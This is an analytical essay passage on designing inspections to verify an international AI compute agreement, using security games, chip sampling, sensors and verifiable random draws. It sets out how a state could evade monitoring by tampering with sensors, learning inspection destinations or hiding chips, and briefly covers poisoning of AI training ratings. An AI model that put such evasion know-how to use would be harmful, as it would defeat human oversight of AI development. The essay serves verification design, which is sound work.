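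The first 12.3 visits all go to fabs and large data centers, because until then the state can expect a payoff above 4 at those sites. The first fraction of a visit goes only to the fabs. After that, each visit lowers the state's best payoff by about 0.51. Once that payoff falls to 4, the 60 medium centers need coverage too, and each further visit lowers it by only 0.11. An inspectorate with 10 visits per period therefore gains far more from an extra visit than one with 30.

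The calculation assumes that any team can inspect any site, but checking a fab's output takes different skills from checking a data center's logs. Suppose the inspectorate has enough fab specialists for only two fab visits per period. Each fab then has a 40% chance of a visit, and the state expects to gain 4.96 from a violation there. Keeping the expected gain at the large data centers to that same level takes 8.4 visits. The remaining 19.6 visits cannot lower the state's best payoff, because it can still gain 4.96 at a fab. In this case, training one more fab specialist would help more than hiring any number of data center inspectors.

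As in the five-site example, one site where visits reveal little can also make extra visits elsewhere useless. Scher and colleagues would allow sites that matter for national security to have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. If inspectors visiting one large military data center detected a violation only 30% of the time, and nothing else there made up for it, the state would expect to gain 4 there even if they came every period. A government that insists on restricted access should therefore have to accept better sensors at the same site.

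Distant sites also take up more of the inspectors' time. If ten of the large data centers were so remote that each visit took as long as two ordinary ones, full deterrence would take the equivalent of 57 visits instead of 48.6. A state could exploit this by building in remote places. Under the draft agreement, every large group of chips might have to be somewhere inspectors can reach within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

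### How many chips to check on a visit

The detection probability at a data center depends partly on how many chips the inspectors examine. In an early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggested that software built into each chip occasionally save a record of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It would do so at random moments, because otherwise the state could replace the weights just before each save. The state would also keep a transcript of every training run, and inspectors would check whether it accounts for the saved weights.

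Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. They would confirm each chip's serial number, read its log and look for tampering. A state that did not want foreign inspectors in its data centers could send the sampled chips to a neutral site instead.

Suppose a forbidden run uses a share q of the chips at a site, and each of those chips has saved incriminating weights with probability r. A chip chosen at random reveals the violation with probability q × r, so a sample of s chips detects it with probability

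1 − (1 − q × r)^s

For example, if a month-long run uses 4,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, q is 4%. If each chip saves its weights every ten days on average, r is 95%. Checking 24 chips detects the run about 60% of the time, which matches the figure in the 85-site example. Checking 60 chips raises this to 90%.

Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, or between four and five per working day. At that rate, a 24-chip visit takes one inspector about a week and a 60-chip visit nearly three weeks. Full deterrence across the 80 data centers requires 45 of the shorter visits per period, at 60% detection, or 30 of the longer ones, at 90%. The longer visits increase the total number of chips checked from about 1,090 to 1,810, so they save time overall only if travel and preparation take more than about two weeks of an inspector's time per trip.

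Small training runs are much harder than large ones to find by sampling chips. To have a 90% chance of detecting a run the size of GPT-3 among 100,000 chips, inspectors would need to check 24,300 chips a year. They would need to check 771 for a run about 30 times larger, and 60 for one 400 times larger. Shavit estimated that checking for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide would take 232,000 chip checks a year and 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

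That estimate assumed 10 million AI chips worldwide. With 20 million chips of the same speed, the sample and the number of inspectors would have to double. Faster chips also make sampling harder, because a run of a given size uses fewer of them. Many chips sold by 2023 also lacked the security features needed for reliable logging.

Shavit also had no dependable way for a chip to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Some chips would therefore be exempt from logging, and sampling could show compliance only among the chips the state let inspectors monitor. The inventory of chips, like the list of sites, has to be complete.

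### Fewer, larger data centers

Scher and colleagues propose to make the inventory manageable by concentrating chips in fewer places. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each state would have to find every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit and bring it into a declared facility. The state would also give inspectors a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, updated at least every 90 days. If there were still too many facilities to monitor, the agreement's technical body could require the state to merge them further.

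Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups of chips might have to move them to a shared building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues expect data centers with 100,000 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure how easy it would be to find those with 1,000 chips, and they expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

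In the 85-site example, suppose the state merges its 60 medium data centers into 24 large ones, each worth 10. Their combined value stays at 240, but full deterrence takes 40.1 visits instead of 48.6. A merged site is worth 2.5 times as much to a cheating state as a medium one, but its deterrence threshold is only 1.75 times as high because the penalty is the same at each site.

Yet merging can hurt an inspectorate that is short of visits. With 30 visits per period, the state's best payoff rises from 2.05 to 2.55, because the inspectorate must now protect 44 large data centers instead of 20. Merging lowers the state's best payoff only if the inspectorate can make more than about 33.5 visits per period. Merging should therefore come with enough inspectors or sensors to guard the larger sites.

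The comparison leaves out some benefits of consolidation, such as less travel and more thorough monitoring at each site. It also assumes that the detection probability stays at 0.6. If a forbidden run of a given size uses a smaller share of the chips at a merged site, inspectors must check more chips there to maintain that probability.

Another option is to make a violation less valuable. With current methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' text questions, but the connections between groups would be too slow for large training runs. They expect that this would need only small changes to existing technology and that inspectors could check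 it without seeing the state's code.

If such limits cut the value of a violation at each medium data center from 4 to 2, full deterrence would take 36.7 visits, fewer than after merging. With 30 visits, the state's best payoff would be 0.66. Inspectors would also need to check the cables and switches to make sure the limits stayed in place. The benefit would shrink if researchers found ways to train large models with less communication between chips.

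### Six layers of verification

Visits are only one way to detect violations. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six monitoring layers, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep trustworthy records of what they run | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
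| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | The analysis still has unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff can report violations safely | Few people may know, and they may be loyal to the state |
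| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted communications and hacking | Other governments have difficulty checking the findings |

The layers cover the inspector's two tasks, which are to confirm that declared AI training and use follow the rules and that no large undeclared use is taking place. The second task includes looking for hidden data centers and for unreported work in known ones. The paper covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months, so it does not claim that the layers would catch a small training run.

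Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of each layer could verify compliance by itself. But they expect that states could circumvent the three hardware layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, though their effectiveness is unclear. An agreement that began soon would have to rely more on visits, interviews and whistleblowers than the six-layer design might suggest.

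*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and similarly finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. Chips that reliably count their own operations could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Power meters can already reveal heavy computing, but they can't by themselves distinguish AI training from climate simulation. Software that classifies computing jobs has identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

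### What a sensor saves, and what it costs

Suppose every data center in the 85-site example has a permanent sensor that detects 30% of violations, independently of any visit. If inspectors visit a center with probability c, the overall detection probability is

1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.6 × c)

A medium data center needs no visits for deterrence, because the 30% chance of detection without a visit already exceeds its threshold of 28.6%. Each large center needs 0.48 visits per period instead of 0.83. Full deterrence, including at the fabs, takes 12.9 visits per period, about a quarter of the original 48.6.

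The saving is fragile because the sensor only just exceeds the threshold at the medium centers. If it detected only 25% of violations, all 60 medium centers would need occasional visits again, and the total would rise to 19.3 visits. An inspectorate that planned for 12.9 visits would need to measure the sensor's performance very accurately.

It would also need to know that the sensors still worked. If the state secretly disabled all of them while inspectors kept to the 12.9-visit schedule, it could expect to gain 4.29 from a violation at a large data center. One flaw in a common sensor design could let the state secretly disable the sensors at all 80 data centers at once.

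Inspectors therefore have to use some visits to check the sensors. Suppose that a visit to a site with a disabled sensor detects either the tampering or the violation 90% of the time, and that the state suffers the full penalty for either. To deter cheating with a disabled sensor, inspectors need to make 19.0 visits per period to medium data centers and 11.1 to large ones. Adding the fabs brings the total to 33.6. The sensors still save about 15 visits, but they would save nearly 36 if the state could not tamper with them.

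Seals and cameras could reduce this burden if tampering left lasting evidence. The IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. An inspector may still find a broken seal months after the tampering, when a short training run may have ended, but that may be too late if the state has already finished training a forbidden model.

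False alarms also use up visits. If each of the 80 sensors raised a false alarm in 5% of periods and inspectors followed up every one, they would make four extra visits per period. Ansari found no published study that measures the false alarm rate of power monitoring, so an inspectorate could not yet plan for these visits with much confidence.

### When several layers fail together

Calculations that combine layers usually multiply the chances that each one misses a violation. If three independent layers each detect half of violations, together they miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, and detect 87.5%.

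Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the state has a disguise that defeats all three layers. If it has no disguise, each layer detects the violation with probability 5/6. Each layer alone still detects half of violations overall, so tests of individual layers would give the same results as before. But the three layers together detect just under 60%, and adding more layers with the same weakness could not raise the detection rate above 60%.

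Some of the six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" share obvious weaknesses. Whistleblower programs and interviews both become less useful if a few loyal people carry out the violation. Network taps and analog sensors would send data to secure computers that both sides trust, so a state that compromised those computers might defeat both layers. Adding a whistleblower program to a power meter may therefore improve detection more than adding another device that relies on the same computers.

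A sensor and a visit can also detect the same violations. Suppose that in the 85-site example, inspectors on a visit would detect every violation that the sensor detects. A violation at a visited site with a sensor then has a 60% chance of being detected, instead of the 72% it would have if the sensor and the visit detected violations independently. Full deterrence takes 16.7 visits instead of 12.9, even if nobody tampers with the sensors.

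An inspectorate can test whether monitoring layers share weaknesses by staging violations and recording which layers miss the same ones. Testing one layer at a time cannot reveal these shared weaknesses. The teams staging the violations would also need to try hard to hide them, since layers that catch clumsy violations may all miss a skilled one.

### Following chips from fab to data center

The 85-site list treats each fab and data center separately, but uncounted chips are useful for training only after someone packages them, moves them and installs them in a data center. A single violation may therefore have to pass several checks, and its chance of success depends on all of them.

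Suppose a state diverts a batch of chips from a fab and gains 12 only if it gets them running without detection. Inspectors use the 30-visit schedule from before, and each check is independent. Assume also that inspectors at a declared data center recognize the extra chips with the usual probability of 0.6. The state can choose among these destinations:

| Destination of the chips | Overall detection probability | State's expected gain |
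|---|---|---|
| Large declared data center | 67% | −2.74 |
| Medium declared data center | 53% | 0.37 |
| Hidden data center | 45% | 2.05 |

The hidden data center is the state's best choice because chips sent there face only one check, at the fab. Without one, the state would use a medium declared data center and gain very little. The 2.05 visits to fabs in the original schedule therefore depend on the implicit assumption that a hidden data center is available. Visits to fabs matter most when the inspector is unsure whether it knows where all the data centers are.

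Inspectors can also look for a point that many routes share. If chips from all five fabs had to pass through two packaging plants, and a visit to either plant detected a diverted batch 80% of the time, deterring diversion would take 1.4 visits per period at the plants, compared with 3.4 at the fabs. Scher and colleagues note that two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, so memory deliveries could provide a similar check. This reduction in visits would disappear if the state built its own packaging plant or found another source of memory.

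Records can link checks at fabs to checks at data centers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would track each new chip from production to installation in a declared data center. States would give 14 days' notice of any transfer and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. If a fab reported 10,000 chips and the data centers registered only 9,600, inspectors would know to look for the missing 400 without visiting any of the sites. An unfamiliar serial number at a data center could reveal that a fab had failed to report a chip.

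A state could explain missing chips by claiming they had broken, so the agreement would count broken chips as working until the state destroyed them under supervision. But matching records cannot reveal a batch that the fab never counted and that never reaches a declared site, so inspectors still have to check the fab's own count.

Game theorists have studied violations that follow a route. McCann and Dahan describe a 2016 model by McCarthy and colleagues in which an illegal logger travels through a road network from a starting point to a destination. The defender chooses which patrol resources to buy with a limited budget, then which stretches of road they will cover. For AI chips, the roads would be the steps from fab to packaging plant to data center.

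With 5 fabs, 2 packaging plants and 80 data centers, there are 800 possible routes. The inspector can predict which one the state will choose without examining them all. If the checks are independent, the chance of avoiding detection is the product of the chances at each step. Taking the negative logarithm of each chance turns this product into a sum, so the safest route to any destination is the one with the smallest sum. Finding it is the same problem as finding the shortest route on a road map, which computers can do quickly. The inspector can adjust the visit probabilities, find the state's new best route and repeat until no further adjustment helps.

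### Mixed teams of people and devices

An inspectorate may have specialists, generalists and portable instruments, each with a different chance of detecting a violation. The usual security game has only one kind of visit, but McCann and Dahan's smuggling model can assign several kinds of inspection resource. In their model, each location can hold a limited amount of illegal goods and receive at most one inspection resource at a time.

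McCann and Dahan's method divides the locations into zones by the value of the goods that the smuggler is likely to hide there. The best resources go to the zone with the most valuable locations, the next best to the second zone, and so on. Within each zone, the resources rotate at random so that every location has the same average detection probability. Their example has five locations and four resources, which detect hidden goods with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.55. The three best resources rotate among the first three locations, giving each an average detection probability of 0.83. The weakest resource always goes to the fourth location, and nobody inspects the fifth.

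Three large data centers from the 85-site example illustrate the benefit of rotation. Suppose specialists detect a violation 90% of the time, generalists 60%, and a portable instrument alone 30%. If each always covers its own site, the state can violate at the site with the instrument and expect to gain 4. If they rotate at random, each site has an average detection probability of 60%, above the 50% threshold, so the state complies at all three.

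McCann and Dahan also show how to choose which resources to buy within a budget before deciding where to send them. They applied the model to drug smuggling through ports in California and Florida, using United Nations seizure records and data on container traffic. In the model, inspectors who knew more about the size of drug shipments could seize up to $20.04 million more in drugs a year in California and $7.38 million more in Florida. An AI inspectorate could use the same approach to compare the value of better intelligence with that of more staff.

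The model allows only one resource to inspect a location at a time, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a team and a permanent sensor at the same data center would detect together. It also allows any resource to go to any location, although a fab specialist may be of little use in a data center. It does not cover deterrence, because its smugglers never choose to comply.

### A proposal for auditing AI systems

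*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes security games for a different part of AI oversight. The defender is an organization that checks AI systems, and the sites are pieces of training data, areas of use or tasks. Milind Tambe, a co-author, led the earlier airport and port projects.

One proposal addresses the risk that an attacker among the people who rate an AI model's answers during training could submit misleading ratings. Earlier research found that corrupting 1–5% of such data can noticeably change a model's behavior. The developer can't recheck every rating, so it would audit a random sample, weighted toward the ratings that could do the most harm.

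Another proposal would divide human experts and weaker AI models among areas such as coding, medicine and law to test a new model before its release. Errors may be more common in coding, but those in medicine could do much more harm. An inspectorate could face the same problem under an international agreement that required safety tests, because it would have too few evaluators to check every result. The third proposal would assign each task to one of several AI models based on their costs and weaknesses.

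The paper contains no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that these methods would find more problems than existing audits. Kim and colleagues support the methods partly by citing the success of earlier security games, including an unproven claim that those games saved more than $100 million. But the earlier games do not show that anyone could estimate the payoffs for an AI audit, and Kim and colleagues identify estimating them as an open problem.

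Some of the proposed uses may have no attacker. Kim and colleagues suggest that the adversary could represent uncertainty about where a model will fail, but a model does not make more medical errors because reviewers spend less time on medicine. If nobody is exploiting the gaps, reviewers should go where they can most reduce expected harm, and a lottery designed to stop an attacker from switching targets may waste some of their time. The case for a security game is stronger for corrupted ratings, where a person may learn which submissions auditors tend to check and change tactics.

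Kim and colleagues also point out that human reviewers, weaker AI models and automated tests make different kinds of errors, and that no common framework exists for treating them as resources in a security game. An inspectorate that combined site visits, chip logs and power sensors would have the same problem. It would need measurements of which violations each method misses before deciding how many visits the logs and sensors could replace.

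## What the state can learn about the schedule

In the basic security game, the state knows the probability of a visit to each site but not where the next team is going. A government that hosts inspectors may know less, because it sees visits rather than probabilities. It may also know more if it learns a team's destination in time to hide a violation.

### What a record of visits reveals

Suppose an inspector visits a site with probability 0.3 each month and keeps that figure secret. The state can estimate it by counting visits. After n months, the standard error of the estimate, meaning its typical distance from the true value, is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n). It is 0.13 after 12 months and 0.07 after 48. If the state sees visits at close to the true rate for a year, it still can't rule out any probability from about 0.04 to 0.56. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 175 years.

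A state that ranks sites from a short record can also get the order wrong. In the five-site example, the inspector visits site 1 with probability 37% and site 2 with probability 30%. In any one year, there is about a 32% chance that site 2 gets more visits than site 1.

*Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, by An, Kempe and colleagues, models an attacker who starts with some belief about the schedule and revises it after each observation. Suppose the state has no idea at first which of n sites the inspector favours, and then sees one visit per period for T periods. It then estimates the probability of a visit to a given site as (v + 1) / (T + n), where v is the number of visits that site has received. With five sites and 12 months of observation, the estimate is 29% for a site with four visits and 6% for a site with none.

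Terrorists may act on even less, because watching a target takes time and risks discovery. In *Security games with surveillance cost and optimal timing of attack execution*, An, Brown and colleagues therefore subtract the burden of surveillance from the attacker's payoff. A host government can observe inspectors with almost no effort or risk, because they announce themselves at the gate. But it gets only one observation per period, so it cannot build up a record any faster.

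### Exploiting the state's ignorance

If the state has seen only a few visits, the inspector could try to take advantage of that. In the smallest example that An and colleagues give, there are two sites, worth 1 and 0.99 to the state, and the inspector loses whatever the state gains. The inspector makes one visit per period. If the state has seen one visit, it violates at the other site, so the inspector does best to divide its visits almost equally and loses 0.497 on average. If the state has seen two visits, there is a good chance that one went to each site, in which case the state believes the odds are equal and chooses site 1 because it is worth slightly more. The inspector then does better by visiting site 1 in 61% of periods, which lowers its average loss to 0.469.

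That gain is smaller than the risk. If the state actually knows the odds, it violates at site 2, and the inspector's average loss rises to 0.60. Even one observation more than the inspector expected raises the loss to 0.53. An and colleagues warn that a schedule tuned to an exact number of observations could backfire seriously if the estimate is slightly off, although their experiments also showed large gains from modeling limited surveillance.

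The alternative is to plan for a state that knows the odds exactly. In a zero-sum game this is safe, because the inspector never does worse than it planned for, whatever the state has seen. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, calculated how much better the inspector might do by adjusting its schedule for the state's limited surveillance. With payoffs between −1 and 1, m teams that can each cover up to d sites, and a state that has seen k draws, the gain is at most on the order of √(ln(mdk) / k), regardless of the total number of sites. They conclude that existing methods may be good enough without the adjustment.

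For monthly inspections, though, this guarantee is weak. The proof limits the difference to at most 2√(ln(mdk + 1) / k) + 2 / (mdk + 1). With one team that visits one site at a time, this limit is 1.08 after a year and 0.61 after four years, on a scale of length 2. The actual difference can be far smaller, and in the two-site example it is only 0.028. Blum and colleagues also show that the result fails if the game is not zero-sum. In one of their examples, the inspector misses out on almost 0.5 even when the state has made many observations.

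### When one schedule works either way

An inspector can often use its Stackelberg schedule without knowing whether the state has worked out the odds. If the state knows them, the inspector should use that schedule, and if not, it should use one from a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that every Stackelberg schedule is also a Nash schedule if a team that may make a trip may also leave out any of the sites on it. This condition always holds if each trip covers only one site.

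The proof first shows that the Nash schedules are exactly those that minimize the state's best payoff. It converts any security game into a zero-sum version, in which the state's payoffs stay the same and the inspector loses whatever the state gains. The state responds to any schedule in the same way in both games. The inspector may value the sites differently, so the proof adjusts the state's strategy to correct for this. It multiplies the probability of a violation at each site by the amount a visit there helps the inspector, divides by the amount it hurts the state, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The inspector then ranks its schedules against these new probabilities in the zero-sum version just as it ranked them against the old ones in the original game. The two games therefore have the same Nash schedules, and in a zero-sum game those are the schedules that minimize the opponent's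 best payoff.

The remaining step is to show that a Stackelberg schedule also minimizes the state's best payoff. Suppose some Stackelberg schedule S does not, and let M be a schedule that does. Consider the sites where the state's expected payoff is highest under S. Because its teams may skip sites, the inspector can reduce M's visits to these sites until the state's payoff at each is just above the minimum. They are still the state's best options, but its payoff there is now lower than under S, so inspectors must visit them more often than under S. The inspector is therefore better off whichever of these sites the state chooses for a violation, so S was not its best commitment.

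Korzhyk and colleagues also found that Nash schedules are interchangeable. If there are several, the inspector can use any of them without knowing which equilibrium the state has in mind.

The result covers the schedule but not the state's response or the inspector's losses. In the five-site example, the inspector uses the same visit probabilities whether or not the state knows them. If the state knows them, the inspector can steer it to site 4, as before, by moving half a percentage point of visits elsewhere, and loses 3.60 on average. In the Nash equilibrium, the state divides its violations among sites 1 to 4 with probabilities of 16%, 19%, 26% and 39%, and the inspector loses 4.68 on average. The inspector therefore benefits if the state knows the visit probabilities. But the state would need about 300 years of monthly visits to detect the shift, so the inspector would have to announce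 it.

Fixed trips can break the equivalence. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one team and four sites, where the team must visit either sites 1 and 2 or sites 3 and 4:

| Site | Inspector's payoff with a visit | Inspector's payoff without | State's payoff with a visit | State's payoff without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

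The state never violates at sites 3 or 4, where it can get at most 1. The inspector would much rather have the violation at site 1 than at site 2. If the state knows the odds, the inspector should toss a fair coin to choose between visiting sites 1 and 2 and visiting sites 3 and 4. The state then expects 3.5 at both site 1 and site 2 and breaks the tie in favour of site 1, which leaves the inspector with 9.5. Half of the trips go to sites 3 and 4, even though the state won't violate there, because visiting sites 1 and 2 more often would make site 2 the better choice for the state.

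If the state cannot see the odds, those empty trips do not affect its decision, so in the Nash equilibrium the inspector always visits sites 1 and 2. The state expects this and violates at site 2, and the inspector gets −2. If the inspector tossed the coin anyway while the state still expected it to visit sites 1 and 2, the inspector would get −2.5.

Letting the team skip site 1 solves the problem. The inspector can then visit site 2 on every trip and site 1 on two thirds of them, a Nash schedule that gives it 9.67 if the state knows the odds. An AI agreement should therefore let a team that flies to a distant province inspect only one of the two data centers there. Air marshals have less freedom. To leave the flight home unprotected, they would have to fly as ordinary passengers and, as Korzhyk and colleagues point out, be willing not to intervene in a hijacking.

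The problem seems to be uncommon. In tests on random games with ten sites, a single violation and trips of two or three sites, the Stackelberg schedule failed to be a Nash schedule in fewer than 6% of cases. That share fell to zero as the number of possible trips grew. The share was much higher when the attacker could strike several sites at once.

Kim and colleagues, who propose security games for auditing AI systems, consider it unrealistic to assume that attackers know an auditing strategy in full. They still treat the assumption as cautious, reasoning that a policy that works under partial leakage will probably work in milder cases. The fixed-trip example is an exception, because the schedule does worse when the state knows less.

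### When the state learns the destination

Drawing on real cases and advice from security experts, An and colleagues assume that an attack is too complex to launch on the same day that the attacker sees where the guards are. The assumption is reasonable for terrorists, but a government that controls a data center can have a forbidden job ready and start it as soon as it learns that the inspectors are going elsewhere.

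In the five-site example, suppose the state learns each month's destination before it acts, and that its violations leave no traces. If the team is going to site 1, which happens 37% of the time, the state violates at site 2 and gains 8. Otherwise, it violates at site 1 and gains 10. Its best expected payoff rises from 2.53 to 9.25. The inspector would do better to give up the lottery and visit site 1 every month, which would limit the state's gain to 8.

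Occasional leaks are enough to defeat deterrence. With 1.80 visits per period, a state that knows only the odds of a visit complies everywhere. If it learns the inspectors' destinations in one month out of ten, it can violate in that month, gaining at least 6 at no risk, and comply in the other nine. Adding visits prevents this only if inspectors go to every site every month.

A host government can learn where inspectors are going in many ways. It issues the visas, so an application from a fab specialist suggests a visit to a fab. It may receive formal notice, and it can see hotel bookings and domestic flights. Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012), in *Adversarial patrolling games*, studied attackers who predict the defender's next moves from its current location. Similarly, a state that sees a team spend Tuesday night in the far north can rule out an inspection by that team in the south on Wednesday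 morning.

The state also learns from the absence of inspectors. If teams are in the country for only four weeks a year, the state knows that no visit can happen in the other 48. An inspectorate could remove this information by keeping staff in the country all year, even without making more visits.

### When one team gives away another

A leak may reveal only part of a draw. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) analysed games in which the attacker learns whether the defender is protecting one particular target. In the paper's example, two teams cover four sites. A violation at site 1 or 2 gives the inspector 1 if a team is there and −2 if not. At sites 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. The state's payoffs are the negatives of these. If nothing leaks, the inspector should visit sites 1 and 2 with probability two thirds each and sites 3 and 4 with probability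 one third each, which gives it 0 on average.

Now suppose the state sees whether a team is at site 1 before it decides. The inspector's result depends on how it pairs the sites:

| Lottery | Inspector's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Sites 1 and 2 with probability 2/3, sites 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 | −1.33 |
| All six pairs, with probabilities from 1/27 to 10/27 | −0.89 |
| Site 1 always, with site 2 (5/9), site 3 (2/9) or site 4 (2/9) | −0.33 |

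The first two lotteries have identical visit probabilities. In the first, a state that sees a team at site 1 knows that sites 3 and 4 are free of inspectors, while in the second it is less certain. The last lottery has different visit probabilities. It always sends a team to site 1, so the state learns nothing by watching that site.

When sites can leak, an inspector therefore cannot plan with visit probabilities alone, as it can in the basic game. Xu and colleagues found evidence that the best lottery is hard to compute in general. In column generation, the step that searches for another set of sites to add becomes NP-hard, though it stays quick if only a few sites can leak. They also tested two simpler remedies that keep the original visit probabilities. One shuffles the order of the sites before each draw, as in the method for choosing two sites on a line. The other picks the lottery with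 maximum entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible over different sets of sites.

The tests used payoff data from Los Angeles airport and simulated games with 20 sites and 10 teams. The best lottery reduced the loss from leakage to about 65% of its usual size on the airport data and to about half in the simulated games. Both simple remedies did nearly as well in the simulated games where any site might leak. They ran in seconds, while the best lottery took about three minutes per game.

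A host state owns and can watch all the sites, so it resembles the attacker in the harsher version of the model, who chooses which target to observe. But the state can use what it sees only if the inspection teams arrive at different times. An inspectorate with two teams in the country could prevent this by having them arrive at the same time.

### Late draws, short notice and lasting traces

These methods do not help if the state learns every destination in advance. Drawing the destinations later does help, because nobody can leak a choice that the inspectorate hasn't made. A team could draw its destination after landing in the country. It would have to be ready for any site on the list, so it would need both fab and data center specialists, their instruments, and visas valid for the whole country. This is expensive if most of the specialists then have nothing to do.

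Notice is harmless if it is shorter than the time the state needs to hide a violation. Stopping a training job takes minutes, so for that violation almost any notice is too long. Removing hardware takes longer. Suppose a data center holds 4,000 uncounted chips in servers of eight, and a crew can remove 20 servers an hour. The crew would need 25 hours to remove them all, so it could not finish with 24 hours' notice, but it could easily finish in the week that the IAEA normally gives before routine inspections of most facilities.

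Traces that last can make advance knowledge useless. In the five-site example, suppose the state always learns this month's destination but not next month's. A violation leaves traces for some time, and later discovery carries the same penalty of 10:

| How long traces last after the month of the violation | State's best payoff |
|---|---|
| No traces | 9.25 |
| One month | 2.53 |
| Three months | 2.00 |

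If traces of a violation last one month, the state can avoid this month's team, but next month's visit to the same site is no less likely. Its best payoff is therefore the same as if it had learned nothing. If traces last three months, a violation at site 1 has a 75% chance of discovery, and the state does best by violating at site 5, which inspectors never visit. The chips Shavit proposes, which save snapshots of a model's weights, would create traces of this kind. By the time inspectors found them, the state might have finished training the model, so the method relies on the penalty to deter the run.

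### Publishing the odds or keeping them secret

An inspectorate can publish the probability that it will inspect each site without revealing where the next team is going. Whether it should publish these probabilities depends partly on how much its interests conflict with the state's.

*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, by Guo, An and colleagues, gives an example in which secrecy is better. A police station protects three districts, with one patrol on half of all days and two on the other half. It hides the number of patrols but not the odds. The police lose 12 if an attack succeeds in district A or B and 2 if it succeeds in C. The attacker gains the same amounts, and a failed attack gives both sides zero.

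On days with two patrols, the police lose 1.5 on average if they reveal both and commit to a schedule. If they show only one, the attacker can't tell which kind of day it is and attacks district A or B, where the two patrols are waiting, so the police lose nothing. On days with one patrol, they lose 6 on average with either policy.

The ranking reverses if the police also gain 8 from stopping an attack in district C. An open schedule that covers A and B heavily pushes the attacker towards C, where the police now benefit from catching him, and they gain 0.5 on average, while secrecy still gives them 0. Guo and colleagues proved that secrecy about the number of patrols is never worse in a zero-sum game, and concluded that it helps only when the game is close to zero-sum.

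An AI agreement is further from zero-sum if deterrence is possible. Both sides prefer compliance to a detected violation, so the inspector wants the state to know that a violation would probably be caught. Suppose the deterrence threshold at a site is 50%, and the inspector visits with probability 55% each month and always detects a violation. The state complies if it knows these odds. If they are secret and the state estimates them from the past year's visits, there is a 26% chance that it has seen five or fewer and wrongly concludes that it would gain from a violation. To lower that chance to about 4%, the inspector would have to visit with probability 70% each month.

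Secrecy can help an inspector who has too few visits to deter violations. If the true probability of a visit is 45%, a state that knows the figure will violate. A state that has to estimate it by counting visits has a 26% chance of seeing seven or more in the year, which would persuade it to comply. But if only weak inspectorates kept their odds secret, states would soon treat secrecy as a sign of weakness.

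Publication also reveals which sites inspectors never visit. This hardly helps the state, which prefers other sites, but member governments might find it hard to defend a schedule that openly gives a site no chance of a visit. In the five-site example, giving site 5 a 1% chance avoids this problem and raises the state's best payoff only from 2.53 to 2.57.

### Keeping to the lottery under pressure

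Published odds are useful only if the inspectorate sticks to them, but the equilibrium gives it a reason to deviate. In the five-site example, the inspector expects the state to violate at site 4, which inspectors visit about 10% of the time. A director who believed that prediction would want to send every team to site 4. If the state expected this, it would violate at site 1 and gain 10.

Host governments will also object to the results of fair draws. Site 1 has almost a one-in-three chance of receiving three visits in a row over a year, which would look like harassment to the company that runs it. An inspectorate might respond with a rule that no site receives visits in two consecutive months.

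If the inspector redrew whenever the lottery repeated a site, the state could violate each month at the site that inspectors had just left, and they would never catch it. The state would gain 7.65 a month on average, three times what it can expect under the original lottery.

A draw that outsiders can check would make such pressure easier to resist, because the director could show that nobody chose the site. Von Stengel's roulette wheel would allow such checks, but the result must also stay secret until the team is ready to leave. One way to combine the two uses a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that anyone can compute from a number but that nobody can practically turn back into the number:

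1. The inspectorate publishes the odds, with each site as a segment of a line from 0 to 1.
2. A sealed device picks a secret random number and publishes its fingerprint.
3. After the team lands, the state announces a number of its own.
4. The device adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. The result falls in one site's segment, and the team goes there.
5. After the visit, the inspectorate publishes its secret number. Anyone can check that the number matches the fingerprint and leads to that site.

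For example, if the secret number is 0.62 and the state announces 0.91, the sum is 1.53, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.53. In the five-site example, this falls in site 2's segment, which runs from 0.374 to 0.678. A real secret number would need dozens of digits, because otherwise the state could try every possible number until one matched the fingerprint.

The inspectorate cannot control the result, because it fixes its number before it hears the state's. The state cannot control it either, unless it steals the inspectorate's secret number, in which case it could choose where the team goes. Adding a third number, announced last by a source that neither side controls, would guard against this.

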